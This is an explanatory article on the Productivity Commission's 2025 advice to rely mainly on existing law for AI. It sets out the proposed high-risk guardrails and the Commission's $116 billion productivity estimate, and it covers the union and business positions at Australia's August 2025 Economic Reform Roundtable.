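# The Productivity Commission's AI advice and Australia's August 2025 Economic Reform Roundtable

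## The Commission, the roundtable and Australia's AI rules in mid-2025

Australia's Economic Reform Roundtable brought business leaders, union officials, community representatives, economists and senior public servants to the Cabinet room in Canberra from 19 to 21 August 2025. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, convened and chaired it to look for reforms that would lift the country's weak productivity growth. One disputed subject was whether Australia needed a dedicated AI law or could rely on existing laws and amend them where they fell short. Two weeks before the roundtable, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy, had advised relying mainly on existing law.

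Three terms recur in the dispute. Technology-neutral regulation addresses a harm whatever tool causes it. For example, a ban on misleading customers applies to a shop whether a salesperson or a chatbot misleads them. AI-specific regulation applies to a product or practice because it uses AI. A gap analysis is a review of whether existing law covers a harm that AI makes more likely or worse, and what to amend if it does not.

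### The Commission and its instructions

An Act of Parliament underpins the Commission's independence, but ministers are free to ignore its recommendations. Chalmers, the minister receiving this advice, had also requested it. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) opens with his terms of reference, which the Commission received on 13 December 2024. He asked for five inquiries, one for each "pillar" of the government's productivity agenda: a dynamic and resilient economy, a skilled workforce, data and digital technology, care services, and cheaper, cleaner energy. His stated reason was that productivity growth in the decade to 2020 had been the slowest in 60 years. The two main measures of productivity are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

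Chalmers asked the Commission for "actionable recommendations", with their benefits quantified where possible. He set interim reports for mid-2025 and final reports within twelve months of the request. His terms of reference did not mention AI. The Commission called for ideas in January 2025 and then picked AI as one of four subjects for the data and digital inquiry, alongside access to data, privacy and digital financial reporting. It defined AI broadly, as systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. The Commission's brief was to find reforms that raise productivity, so its advice is not a general assessment of AI's dangers.

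Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson conducted the data and digital inquiry, but Danielle Wood, the Commission's chair, attended the roundtable. The interim report of 5 August contained draft recommendations, open to comment until 15 September, so the roundtable's participants had provisional advice. The report also sought views on proposed copyright changes, including a text and data mining exception that would let developers copy protected works without permission for machine analysis, including AI training.

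Chalmers had set the mid-2025 deadline for these reports six months before anyone announced the roundtable, so the Commission did not write them for that meeting. By late June, though, the journalist Brandon How reported in *Treasurer extends reform roundtable invites, launches public consultation* that the five inquiries would inform the discussion.

### The law in force

Australia had no general AI statute in mid-2025, but many laws already applied to businesses that built or used AI. Economy-wide statutes covered privacy, consumer protection, competition, discrimination, online safety, corporations and intellectual property. Other laws covered particular sectors, such as medical devices, motor vehicles, aviation and financial services.

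Some regulators had already applied these general powers to AI. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, issued guidance in September 2023 for software that may include large language models. It expected developers to identify the source of their training and testing text and show that it suited Australian patients. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered a mandatory code for search engines that took effect in March 2024. Under the code, AI-enabled search services must take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of their results and, where relevant, make clear to users when they are interacting with an AI feature. Regulators could therefore sometimes impose AI-specific duties without an AI-specific Act, provided another statute gave them enough power.

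On 5 September 2024 the government released two further documents, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave organisations practical, non-binding guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The department designed the two to match, so that a business following the voluntary standard would be preparing for the mandatory guardrails.

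The department argued that existing law had gaps. Many statutes assume that a human acts or makes the decision. Many also impose duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service, but not on the developers who design and train it. Most remedies come after the harm, and a person who suspects unfair treatment may struggle to prove it when nobody can trace how the system reached its result. Thresholds and penalties also vary between sectors.

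### The ten guardrails

Under the proposal, a developer or deployer of high-risk AI would have had to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the rules;
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks;
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can understand, oversee and intervene in it;
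6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are interacting with AI, and when content is AI-generated;
7. give people whom the system harms a way to complain or contest the outcome;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system meets the other guardrails.

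The tenth guardrail would have given the scheme much of its force. An organisation would have needed the assessment before placing a high-risk system on the market, and again after any change that significantly affected compliance. The department had not decided whether the developer, a third party or a government body would do the assessment. The cost of the guardrails depended heavily on that choice, because an inspection by a regulator is a very different burden from a self-assessment.

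The department proposed principles rather than a fixed list for deciding what counted as "high-risk". An organisation would consider the risk of harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health and safety, and legal rights or similarly significant interests. It would also consider harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then weigh how severe and widespread any harm might be.

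The department's workplace examples show which uses might have counted as high-risk. Software that scans CVs and determines whether an applicant is suitable would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. A rostering system could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data probably would not be. Principles of this kind can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and they don't catch a harmless use merely because it belongs to a listed category. But they leave each business to classify its own uses of AI. The department recognised this problem and asked whether a list, as in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill then before parliament, would give more certainty.

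The department treated general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, separately. These include the models behind chatbots. Because no developer can foresee every use, the department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them. Developers would have had to test for dangerous capabilities by trying to provoke them, and to tell the government about training runs for large, state-of-the-art models that might develop such capabilities. The department was not fully settled on covering every general-purpose model, and asked whether a narrower test would do, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. It also wanted Australia's rules to line up with foreign ones, because other countries produced most of the highly capable models.

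The paper offered three ways to put the guardrails into law.

| Option | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main weakness, in the department's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific approach | Agencies add the guardrails to existing laws, sector by sector | Existing regulators, with their existing powers | Slow, and likely to produce different rules in different sectors |
| Framework legislation | One Act defines "high-risk" and the guardrails, which take effect once other laws refer to them | Existing regulators, with their existing penalties | Gaps remain wherever existing laws do not reach, including some developers |
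| A new AI Act | One Act imposes the duties directly and gives way to sector laws that already meet its standard | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with wider powers | Duplicate duties unless carefully drafted, and time and money to set up the regulator |

Under the domain-specific approach, a government could impose all ten guardrails through existing statutes. When people later put the choice between an AI Act and existing statutes to the roundtable, a decision against the Act would not by itself have ruled out the guardrails.

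Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024, *Taking responsibility*). When the roundtable met ten months later, the government had still not chosen an option. The Commission's interim report had just recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete.

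### The roundtable

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the roundtable on 10 June 2025, five weeks after his Labor government won re-election. Treasury's event page (2025) gives the roundtable's purpose as building consensus on raising productivity, making the economy more resilient and strengthening the budget. Anyone could submit a proposal, and almost 900 organisations and individuals did. Treasury's *Invitations to Economic Reform Roundtable and opening of consultation* (2025) required proposals to serve the national interest, have no net cost to the budget, and be specific and practical.

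The participants had no power to decide anything. Chalmers told them on the first morning that he had chosen the Cabinet room so that they would face the trade-offs ministers face, "not to take decisions for them, but to inform them". He hoped they would agree on general directions for reform, a handful of specific changes, and subjects for further work. Albanese (2025), in *Opening remarks*, told the group that he did not expect it to solve all of the issues around AI in three days, but that its ideas would shape the agenda and public debate.

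A core group of 23 had seats at every session. Treasury's *More invitations issued to the Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) lists 22 of them, along with two alternates for the union leaders. Reserve Bank Governor Michele Bullock appears to be the other: the seating plan in Curtis, in *Who was in the room for the first Economic Reform Roundtable*, puts her at the table. The core members with the most direct interest in AI rules were:

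- Danielle Wood of the Productivity Commission;
- Sally McManus and Michele O'Neil of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation;
- Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia, Andrew McKellar of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, Innes Willox of the Australian Industry Group and Matthew Addison of the Council of Small Business Organisations;
- Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, the technology industry's lobby group;
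- Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of the competition and consumer regulator.

Matt Comyn of the Commonwealth Bank, Cassandra Goldie of the Australian Council of Social Service, the shadow treasurer Ted O'Brien and the independent MP Allegra Spender also had core seats.

Another 25 people came for single sessions. Treasury's *Session‑specific invitations issued to the Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) lists two for "AI and innovation", Robyn Denholm and Ming Long. Denholm chaired the government's review of research and development and the carmaker Tesla, and sat on the Tech Council's board. Long chaired the CSIRO, the national science agency. No organisation of authors, musicians or publishers appears on Treasury's lists, although SBS News' *What is the economic reform roundtable and what will it achieve?* had noted before the event that creative bodies were among the critics of lighter AI rules.

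Black and the ACTU had made their positions public before the AI session began. Black saw no need to change the law at that stage, according to Michael West Media's *Red tape ‘win-wins’ at summit ahead of thorny AI issue*, while the ACTU wanted the government to make employers consult staff before introducing AI tools. Under the unions' proposal, employers would first have to reach an enforceable agreement with staff, called an AI Implementation Agreement.

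Wood's presentation and the AI session were both on the second day, 20 August, which was devoted to productivity. Treasury's agenda, *Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025), lists Wood's talk, "Productivity and reform", from 8.10 to 8.30am. The last session, "AI and innovation", was scheduled from 2.50 to 5.10pm. It was 50 minutes longer than the session on competition and 70 minutes shorter than the one on regulation and approvals, but it also had to cover innovation policy generally.

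Michael West Media's *Trade and skills under spotlight in ‘promising’ talks* (2025) reported that the meeting was closed to reporters after the opening remarks and that participants could not bring mobile phones into the room. Participants were free to talk afterwards, according to Michelle Grattan in Open Forum's *The roundtable and after* (2025). Accounts of the AI session therefore rest on official summaries and on what participants said afterwards. Claims about who persuaded whom need some caution, because Chalmers had a reason to stress agreement and the business and union leaders each had members to satisfy.

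Some also suspected that the government had settled the results in advance. The week before the meeting, the ABC, the national broadcaster, published leaked Treasury advice, and O'Brien said the government had "engineered" the event to rubber-stamp Labor policy. Albanese answered that ideas would go through normal government processes. The leaked proposals that SBS News described concerned housing and environmental approvals, so they are poor evidence of any settled plan for AI.

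### Dates

- 13 December 2024: the Commission receives Chalmers's request for five inquiries.
- January 2025: the Commission asks the public for reform ideas.
- 3 May: Labor wins the federal election.
- 10 June: Albanese announces the roundtable.
- 27 June: Treasury issues invitations to Wood and to union, business and community leaders, and opens public submissions.
- 18 July: Treasury names more core participants.
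- 25 July: submissions close.
- 1 August: Treasury releases the agenda.
- 5 August: the Commission publishes its interim report on data and digital technology.
- 6 August: Treasury names the session-only participants, including Denholm and Long.
- 18 August: Wood speaks at the National Press Club in Canberra.
- 19 August: the roundtable opens.
- 20 August: Wood gives her presentation in the morning, and participants discuss AI in the afternoon.
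- 21 August: Chalmers closes the roundtable.

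## The Commission's case for relying on existing law, and Danielle Wood's part in making it

The Commission's three draft recommendations on AI set an order in which the government should try legal remedies, with AI-specific law at the end.

In draft recommendation 1.1, the Commission asked the government to complete, publish and act on the gap analyses its agencies had begun, and to start the missing ones immediately. Each analysis would cover how people use AI in a particular field, how much risk of harm it adds, and, before any change to the law, whether better guidance or enforcement would be enough to deal with that risk.

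Draft recommendation 1.2 made AI-specific regulation a last resort. Under it, the government should consider such regulation for a use of AI only if existing rules cannot be adapted far enough and technology-neutral rules are also not feasible.

In draft recommendation 1.3, the Productivity Commission applied the same test to the mandatory guardrails and asked the government to pause work on them until the reviews were complete. Elsewhere in its interim report, it said the pause should last until the government had also implemented the reviews' findings. It set no deadline for either step, so it is unclear how long the pause would have lasted.

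Two of the four public reviews the Commission listed had finished. The health department found that its legislation might need minor amendments. The Therapeutic Goods Administration found its framework for medical devices robust, though some legal definitions needed updating to fit products that use AI. Treasury's review of consumer law and the Attorney-General's Department's work on copyright were either unfinished or unpublished.

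### Old harms made cheaper

The Productivity Commission began its argument for the recommendations with the claim that few of AI's dangers are wholly new. It took its list of dangers, which covers malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Commission concluded that regulators should deal with the extra risk AI creates, rather than treat each harm as a new problem.

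It then sorted high-risk uses by the remedy they need. Existing law, sometimes with amendments, can deal with some, such as misuse of personal information. Others need a new law that applies whatever technology is used. In 2024, for example, Parliament banned sharing sexual images without consent, whether they are real photographs or deepfakes. A third group would need AI-specific rules, and the gap analyses would show which uses belong in it.

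The Commission objected that the guardrails would apply to all three groups. They might also treat most commercial chatbots as high-risk by default, however well existing law already dealt with them. Many developers would then have to follow two sets of rules to achieve the same result.

Its main example was a medical device that uses AI. The Therapeutic Goods Administration had compared the ten guardrails with its own rules and found close parallels to all of them, so a company lawfully selling such a device in Australia probably already does what the guardrails would require. If the guardrails became law, the company would have to demonstrate compliance twice without making patients any safer.

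This is good evidence of duplication in one industry, but medical devices are among the most closely regulated products in the economy. The Commission did not show a similar overlap for, say, software that screens job applicants. The amount of duplication also depends on how Parliament drafts the law. The new AI Act that the industry department put forward as an option would not have applied where sector laws already met its standard, so the device maker might have had only one set of rules to satisfy.

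The grouping is also somewhat circular. The Commission wrote that other laws can "by definition" deal with the first two groups, which is true but does not establish how many uses fall into the third. If very few do, the guardrails are mostly unnecessary, but if many do, the pause leaves people unprotected while the reviews continue. The Commission could not settle this in August 2025 because most of the reviews that would answer it did not yet exist or were not public.

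The Commission also favoured outcomes over prescribed procedures in the rest of the report. It proposed letting businesses comply with privacy law by meeting an outcome, such as acting in a person's best interests, instead of following each procedural rule. It opposed a new right to have personal data erased, and proposed cheaper ways for people to obtain and share data about themselves, such as a tenant's record of rent payments.

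### The $116 billion estimate

The Commission judged the risk of overregulation in light of the large potential gain from AI. It thought AI would probably raise Australia's multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty. Published estimates ranged from 0.5% to 13%. The Commission reached its own figure by revising the lowest, which came from the economist Daron Acemoglu.

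Both calculations use Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of economic activity affected multiplied by the average gain in the affected part.

| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Multifactor productivity gain in that share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
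| Gain for the whole economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of visual tasks a single firm could profitably automate at 2022 prices. The Commission thought this too low because computing costs are falling quickly, a firm can rent a ready-made tool instead of building one, and computer vision may be a poor guide to language models, which can help workers with many different tasks. It assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of exposed tasks, and half ready-made ones, profitable for 90%. The average is 70%, and 70% of 20% is 14%.

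To estimate the gain per task, the Commission started with Acemoglu's figure of a 21.5% saving in labour. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, which receives 53.5% of income in the affected American industries, so the multifactor gain is 53.5% of 21.5%, or 11.5%. The Commission argued that AI often saves capital too. If AI lets eight programmers do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space. The Commission assumed that half of uses save only labour, for a gain of 11.4% at Australia's slightly lower labour share, and that half save both labour and capital, for a gain of 21.5%. The average gain is 16.4%.

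The adoption rate affects the result most. Changing only that number raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.53% to about 1.6%, while changing only the gain per task raises it to about 0.75%. The Commission based both of its half-and-half splits on judgement rather than measurement. The calculation also assumes that firms will adopt AI wherever it is profitable, and doesn't allow for managers who misjudge it or customers who refuse to use it.

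The Commission converted the result to labour productivity by dividing 2.3% by 0.53, labour's share of income in Australia, which gave about 4.3%. Labour productivity rises by more than multifactor productivity because firms also invest in more capital as they become more productive. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is $116 billion, or about $4,300 a person.

The Commission estimates that, after a decade of AI adoption, GDP would be about $116 billion a year higher than without AI, at current levels of population and employment. Its wording, "an extra $116 billion of GDP over the next decade", is easy to misread. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, took it for a ten-year total in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*. The arithmetic does not support that reading, and the Commission's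 estimate is much larger than they supposed.

However, the $116 billion estimate does not measure the effect of any regulatory choice. The Commission acknowledged that it had not been able to estimate the impact of its AI proposals directly, and offered the figure as a benchmark. No step in the calculation depends on whether Australia adopts the guardrails, so the estimate doesn't show how much of that sum they would put at risk.

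The estimate also leaves out the cost of harm, which was one of the main complaints from Davis and colleagues. They gave scams as an example. Australians lost more than $2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over a quarter in early 2025. The three attributed the whole increase to AI, which makes their suggested extra cost of around $500 million a year a rough figure. It is also small beside $116 billion, but scams are only one of the harms they listed, and the Commission did not estimate the cost of any of them.

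They also doubted that the gains would arrive as projected, citing evidence that included a study of 25,000 Danish workers in which chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. That study is weaker evidence against the Commission than it looks, because workers can produce more without earning more or working less. The Commission noted that most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier AI models and that the gains were growing.

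### Wood's speech and presentation

King and Abramson led the inquiry, and Wood argued its case in public and then in the Cabinet room. She had been laying the groundwork since July, when the Sydney Morning Herald published her article *Five topics for the Productivity Roundtable* (2025). In it, she pointed out that Australian productivity had returned to its 2016 level.

In *Growth mindset*, a speech to the National Press Club on 18 August, the day before the roundtable opened, Wood (2025) said governments had let economic growth become a lower priority. Her main evidence was the spread of regulation. For example, a would-be café owner in Brisbane has to complete a 31-step questionnaire about approvals and licences before serving a coffee. Wood still wanted governments to regulate, but she wanted ministers to consider how much each new rule would slow growth.

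Of the Commission's five areas of reform, Wood picked data and digital technology as the one that would "shift the dial" on productivity. On AI, she quoted the $116 billion and $4,300 figures and said that "we must not regulate our way out of this opportunity". She thought a new, overarching framework for AI was the wrong approach because the risks were "mainly existing risks" and laws on product safety, discrimination and fraud already covered most of them. She wanted agencies to urgently finish finding and fixing the gaps in those laws.

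Wood was less cautious in the speech than the Commission had been in its report. She said that broad technology regulation "has been shown overseas" to reduce innovation, digital jobs and investment, but gave no source in her footnotes. The interim report said only that Europe's privacy law "appears" to have stifled innovation. She also described the $4,300 as a yearly boost to incomes "over that period", which could suggest that Australians would receive the full amount from the first year. On the Commission's figures, the gain would build gradually, adding about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. That is useful compared with the long-run average growth of 1.6% she cited, but AI alone would not return growth to that average.

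Two days later she opened the roundtable's second day. Treasury printed her slides as handouts so that participants could follow when she went through them quickly. According to press reports, she called for smarter approval rules for housing and clean energy. She said an apartment complex that takes seven to ten years to develop can be built in one or two.

Chalmers gave Wood's work a prominent place that morning. A draft of his opening remarks, which Treasury later released under freedom-of-information law, described the interim reports as "key inputs" to the day's discussion and adopted her advice to "regulate with growth in mind". In the remarks he delivered, he thanked Wood for five reports that many participants had been "responding to and grappling with" (Australian Treasury, 2025). Participants had therefore already heard from Wood, whose commission had advised against a new AI law,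 before the AI session that afternoon. Nobody from the industry department, which had proposed the guardrails, gave a presentation, though Treasury's seating plan for the session had a place for the department's minister, Tim Ayres.

### Does a new law deter investment or provide certainty?

Most people in this dispute agreed that unclear rules discourage investment. An article in Australian Outlook (2025) called the problem a "policy risk premium", which keeps company boards from approving spending on AI. The participants disagreed about whether a new AI law would add to the uncertainty or end it.

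The Productivity Commission relied mainly on what businesses had told it. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, said that the unfinished legislative process had created a "wait-and-see" effect and dampened investment. The association favoured relying on existing law, with any new laws limited to high-risk uses. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the status of the guardrails, when they might take effect, who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk, and what would count as high-risk. Montu, a healthcare company, said that unclear guidelines and liability had made people hesitant to adopt AI. It feared regulatory overreach, but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

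These three submissions are evidence that uncertainty is costly, but not that an AI law would be. Enacting a set of guardrails could resolve all of MYOB's questions. Westpac argued more directly against new rules, saying that financial firms already face extensive regulation, much of which applies when they use AI, and that an overly burdensome regime would hinder innovation. But it wrote this in 2024, before the Commission's inquiry called for ideas, and like the other companies it had an interest in lighter rules.

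The Commission replied that the guardrails would not provide the promised certainty, because courts might have to interpret them and they would overlap with laws that businesses already follow. The Commission thought the government could reassure investors more cheaply by announcing a strong preference for technology-neutral rules, with AI-specific law as a last resort. Businesses could then treat a costly economy-wide AI law as unlikely.

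As evidence from abroad, the Productivity Commission cited studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In one, venture investment in EU technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States, and in another, the number of new apps entering the market fell by half. These effects are large enough to make it hard to accept the claim from Davis and colleagues that there is "little, if any, evidence" of privacy laws stifling innovation. They were more persuasive in saying that the Commission had ignored the harms the GDPR probably prevented. The GDPR also covers personal data across the whole economy, whereas the guardrails were aimed at high-risk uses and general-purpose models, so its effects are only a rough guide to what the guardrails would do.

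The Commission said it could not tell how far worries about regulation had reduced investment in Australia. It also could not establish whether the country was behind in adopting AI. In one international survey, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48%. In another, of workers and students in Asia and the Pacific, Australians used it less than average. Demand for AI skills in Australian job advertisements had grown 36% more slowly than the global benchmark, but that could mean either slow adoption or early adoption that had levelled off.

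The Human Technology Institute examined the question of certainty with e61, an economic research institute whose chief executive, Michael Brennan, had chaired the Commission before Wood. In *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) started from the economics of investment that a firm can't easily undo. To get much out of AI, a firm has to retrain staff and reorganise its work as well as buy software. If a later rule might make that spending worthless, the firm has more reason to wait. They drew on earlier research that linked policy uncertainty to lower investment and employment, but they did not measure AI investment in Australia either.

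Brennan and colleagues compared three approaches. A deliberately permissive one could speed up adoption at first, but a scandal might then provoke a sudden change of policy, and the states might fill the gap with conflicting laws. A detailed AI-specific law would initially give clarity, but could date quickly and burden small firms. They preferred technology-neutral law, with exceptions where it clearly fails, provided that regulators have enough resources and give clear guidance. Their position on the type of law was therefore close to the Commission's. They also cited some evidence that a rise in uncertainty harms the economy more than an equal fall helps it, which is a reason to avoid large, unexpected changes in regulation.

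The sharper disagreement was over the pause. Davis and colleagues argued that reviewing all of Australian law before acting would be a "Herculean" task that prolonged the uncertainty the Commission wanted to end, and that a crisis in the meantime might push Parliament into legislating badly. They wanted a quick review of the areas of greatest risk while work on the guardrails continued. Their argument somewhat overstates what the Commission asked for, since it expected each regulator to review only its own field. But under the draft recommendation the guardrails had to wait for all of the reviews, so the pause would have lasted until the slowest agency finished.

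The three also proposed a "third way", a framework Act that would define AI risk and require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to reduce it. The Act would presume that a person responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects unless they could show otherwise. Other laws could depart from these default rules, which would avoid some of the duplication in the medical-device example. The joint paper with e61 recommended preferring technology-neutral law but did not propose a framework Act.

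I think the evidence favours the Commission on starting with existing law, and its critics on the open-ended pause.

### Risks that no existing regulator covers

The claim that most AI harms are old is weakest for general-purpose models. Davis and colleagues considered the loss of skills through over-reliance on language models an entirely new risk. The Commission's own report lists more serious candidates, including loss of control over AI systems and AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, which it took from the International AI Safety Report. Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, had also warned the inquiry that AI could make terrorist attacks easier. But the Commission drew the examples for its argument from energy use, copyright, deepfakes and the manipulation of opinion, where it is much easier to argue that the harms are old.

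Even a harm that predates AI may have no regulator with the power to prevent it. Terrorism is already a crime, but criminal law mostly applies to the attacker, not to the company whose model helped. Many other laws also put no duties on AI developers, as the industry department had noted. The Commission wanted regulators with expertise in particular uses to do the gap analyses. That works for a medical device or a misleading advertisement, but it is not obvious which regulator would review the dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose model. None of the four public reviews the Commission listed had that task.

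The Commission could answer that Australia has limited influence over these models. Australia imports much of its AI, and the Commission thought it should generally be a "regulation taker", following the rules of larger economies while pressing its interests in international forums. But in mid-2025 there was no common set of rules to follow. The European Union had its AI Act, Japan had passed a law without penalties, and a Canadian bill had stalled. Foreign protections also don't always reach Australians. Davis and colleagues pointed out that Meta let European users opt out of having their data used to train its AI models, but did not offer Australians the same choice because Australian law did not require it.

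The Commission's last-resort test leaves room for rules on general-purpose models. AI-specific regulation would be justified if existing law could not be adapted to a danger and no technology-neutral rule would work. But someone would have to carry out the review first, and in the meantime the government would have paused the proposal to require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

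## What unions and business argued

The Productivity Commission's advice was about which laws should govern AI. The unions wanted a new law, but they mainly demanded that employees have a say before their employer introduces AI. Employer groups opposed both. Businesses were divided over copyright, with media companies siding with the unions against the technology industry.

### The unions' proposal

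The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) published its plan on 29 July 2025, three weeks before the roundtable. *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (ACTU, 2025) proposed requiring employers to reach an AI Implementation Agreement with their workforce. Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, retraining, openness about the technology in use, and the privacy of workers' data. A national AI Act and a National AI Authority would support the agreements. Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, said employers without an agreement should be denied government contracts and government funding such as research and development incentives.

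The ACTU described the agreements as a way to make employers consult their staff, but a duty to agree is much stronger than a duty to consult, which lets an employer go ahead over staff objections. If an employer needed an agreement, staff could block its plans unless someone had the power to break a deadlock, and the ACTU did not propose a procedure for that. It also did not explain whether a firm willing to give up public money could introduce AI without an agreement. Business groups read the plan as a union veto, which was reasonable given its wording.

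Mitchell's argument was partly about productivity. He said AI works well when the people who do a job help decide how to use it, because they know how the work gets done. But they will not cooperate if they expect to lose their jobs to it. A guarantee of job security removes that fear, so the firm gets more out of the technology. Mitchell also thought the agreements would protect employers that already consulted properly by holding other firms to the same standard.

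When the Commission's interim report appeared a week later, the ACTU accused it of ignoring this reasoning. The union federation's *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* cited academic research and best-practice examples in which consultation and joint design led to the most effective use of AI.

Some evidence supports the unions. Amanda Rishworth, the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, described several studies in an April 2026 speech (Rishworth, in *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney*). The most relevant was a 2025 study by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser, which found that businesses get the best return on AI when they involve workers in introducing it. In research from the London School of Economics, 93% of workers whose employers had trained them in AI used it in their jobs, compared with just over half of the others.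 The trained workers saved 11 hours a week and the untrained ones saved five. Employers may choose to train the people whose work suits AI best, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Mitchell's claim about fear also looks sound, since 73% of workers in a poll Rishworth cited expected AI to be bad for job security. But these findings support involving and training workers, which an employer can do without a binding agreement. They don't show that requiring such an agreement would work as well. A job guarantee might also remove some of the savings that led a firm to buy the tool.

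The unions softened their tone at the roundtable. ACTU secretary Sally McManus said she was not calling for "over-regulating" AI, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. She still wanted an AI Act but told reporters that a fair outcome mattered more to the unions than any particular mechanism. Two weeks later, the ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) repeated the call for agreements and a national authority. It did not mention the funding penalty or an AI Act, though Mitchell still wanted a "national regulatory framework" that would bind every employer.

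### What business wanted

Innes Willox, chief executive of the Australian Industry Group, rejected the union plan within a day (O'Neill, 2025, *ACTU’s AI ultimatum sets stage for showdown at productivity summit*). In the group's *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation, undermine productivity*, Willox called the plan a "stalking horse" for greater union power at work. He thought it especially wrong to use government purchasing to reward firms that struck deals with unions. He accepted that involving workers would sometimes help, but said that in other cases it "simply isn't feasible let alone desirable". He did not say how to tell these cases apart, and his main objection was to letting anyone other than the employer decide.

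The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, made the fuller case on regulation. Its *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (June 2025) took a similar position to the Commission's interim report, which came out two months later. It estimated that existing law solves "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential problems with AI, and called for the government to enforce that law and amend it where necessary. Its only reference for the 80% is a page of a Senate committee hearing transcript, so the figure is a rough impression.

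The council's evidence from Europe was weaker than the privacy-law studies the Commission used. The council said European rules had delayed Meta's Llama 4 models there by 18 months compared with the United States. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months before the council's paper, so nobody could yet have observed an 18-month delay. The council's other example, a setback for Apple's AI features, resulted from the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. That example supports the council's broader warning that many kinds of regulation can slow AI, but not its case against an AI Act.

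Chief executive Bran Black argued that regulating too early could cause the job losses it was meant to prevent. He told the ABC that if the rules drove investment overseas, jobs would follow (HRD's *Don't let fear drive AI regulation, business group warns*). To calm fears about automation, the council also said that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had made only one obsolete, the elevator operator. This is a poor guide to what happens to workers, because an occupation can survive with a small fraction of its former workforce. The Productivity Commission was more candid about "painful transitions", citing a World Economic Forum forecast that AI and information processing would displace 9 million jobs worldwide by 2030, even as they created 11 million.

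If a thorough review found "clear and compelling evidence" of gaps, the Business Council would accept a new framework law that gave existing regulators common definitions and tools. This resembles the middle option in the industry department's 2024 paper, though the council wanted businesses to identify their own high-risk uses and wanted no special duties on general-purpose models. The council also set a June 2026 deadline for the work, which the Commission had not done.

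The council proposed an independent AI Safety Institute, funded by government and industry, to research what the most capable models can do and develop ways to test AI systems. This would partly fill the gap that the Commission's plan left for such models. But the institute would not be a regulator, so it could publish a worrying result but not keep the model off the market.

The other business groups said less publicly about AI. Andrew McKellar of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry called for practical ideas to tackle excessive regulation, but he was discussing housing and project approvals. On the last evening, the Chamber and the Council of Small Business Organisations joined the two larger groups in a statement, published by the Australian Industry Group, that supported cutting red tape and opposed higher taxes. Tax was linked to AI because the unions also wanted employers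 to pay a levy for worker training. Michael West Media reported that business groups opposed the levy. Still, the statement is weak evidence of what small firms wanted from AI law.

The Tech Council, under Scott Farquhar, had a direct commercial interest in faster AI adoption. In 2023, it and Microsoft estimated that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, depending on how quickly businesses adopted it. The Business Council used those figures to argue for speed. They come from an industry group and a company that sells AI, and they do not measure what any particular regulation would cost.

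The Business Council and the Australian Industry Group both wanted to rely mainly on existing law and leave decisions about AI to employers. But the Business Council had a new law in mind as a fallback, while the Australian Industry Group's Innes Willox was more worried that the roundtable would lead to further changes in workplace relations law. Businesses were more divided over copyright, where the interests of News Corp and the record companies conflicted with those of firms that wanted material for training AI.

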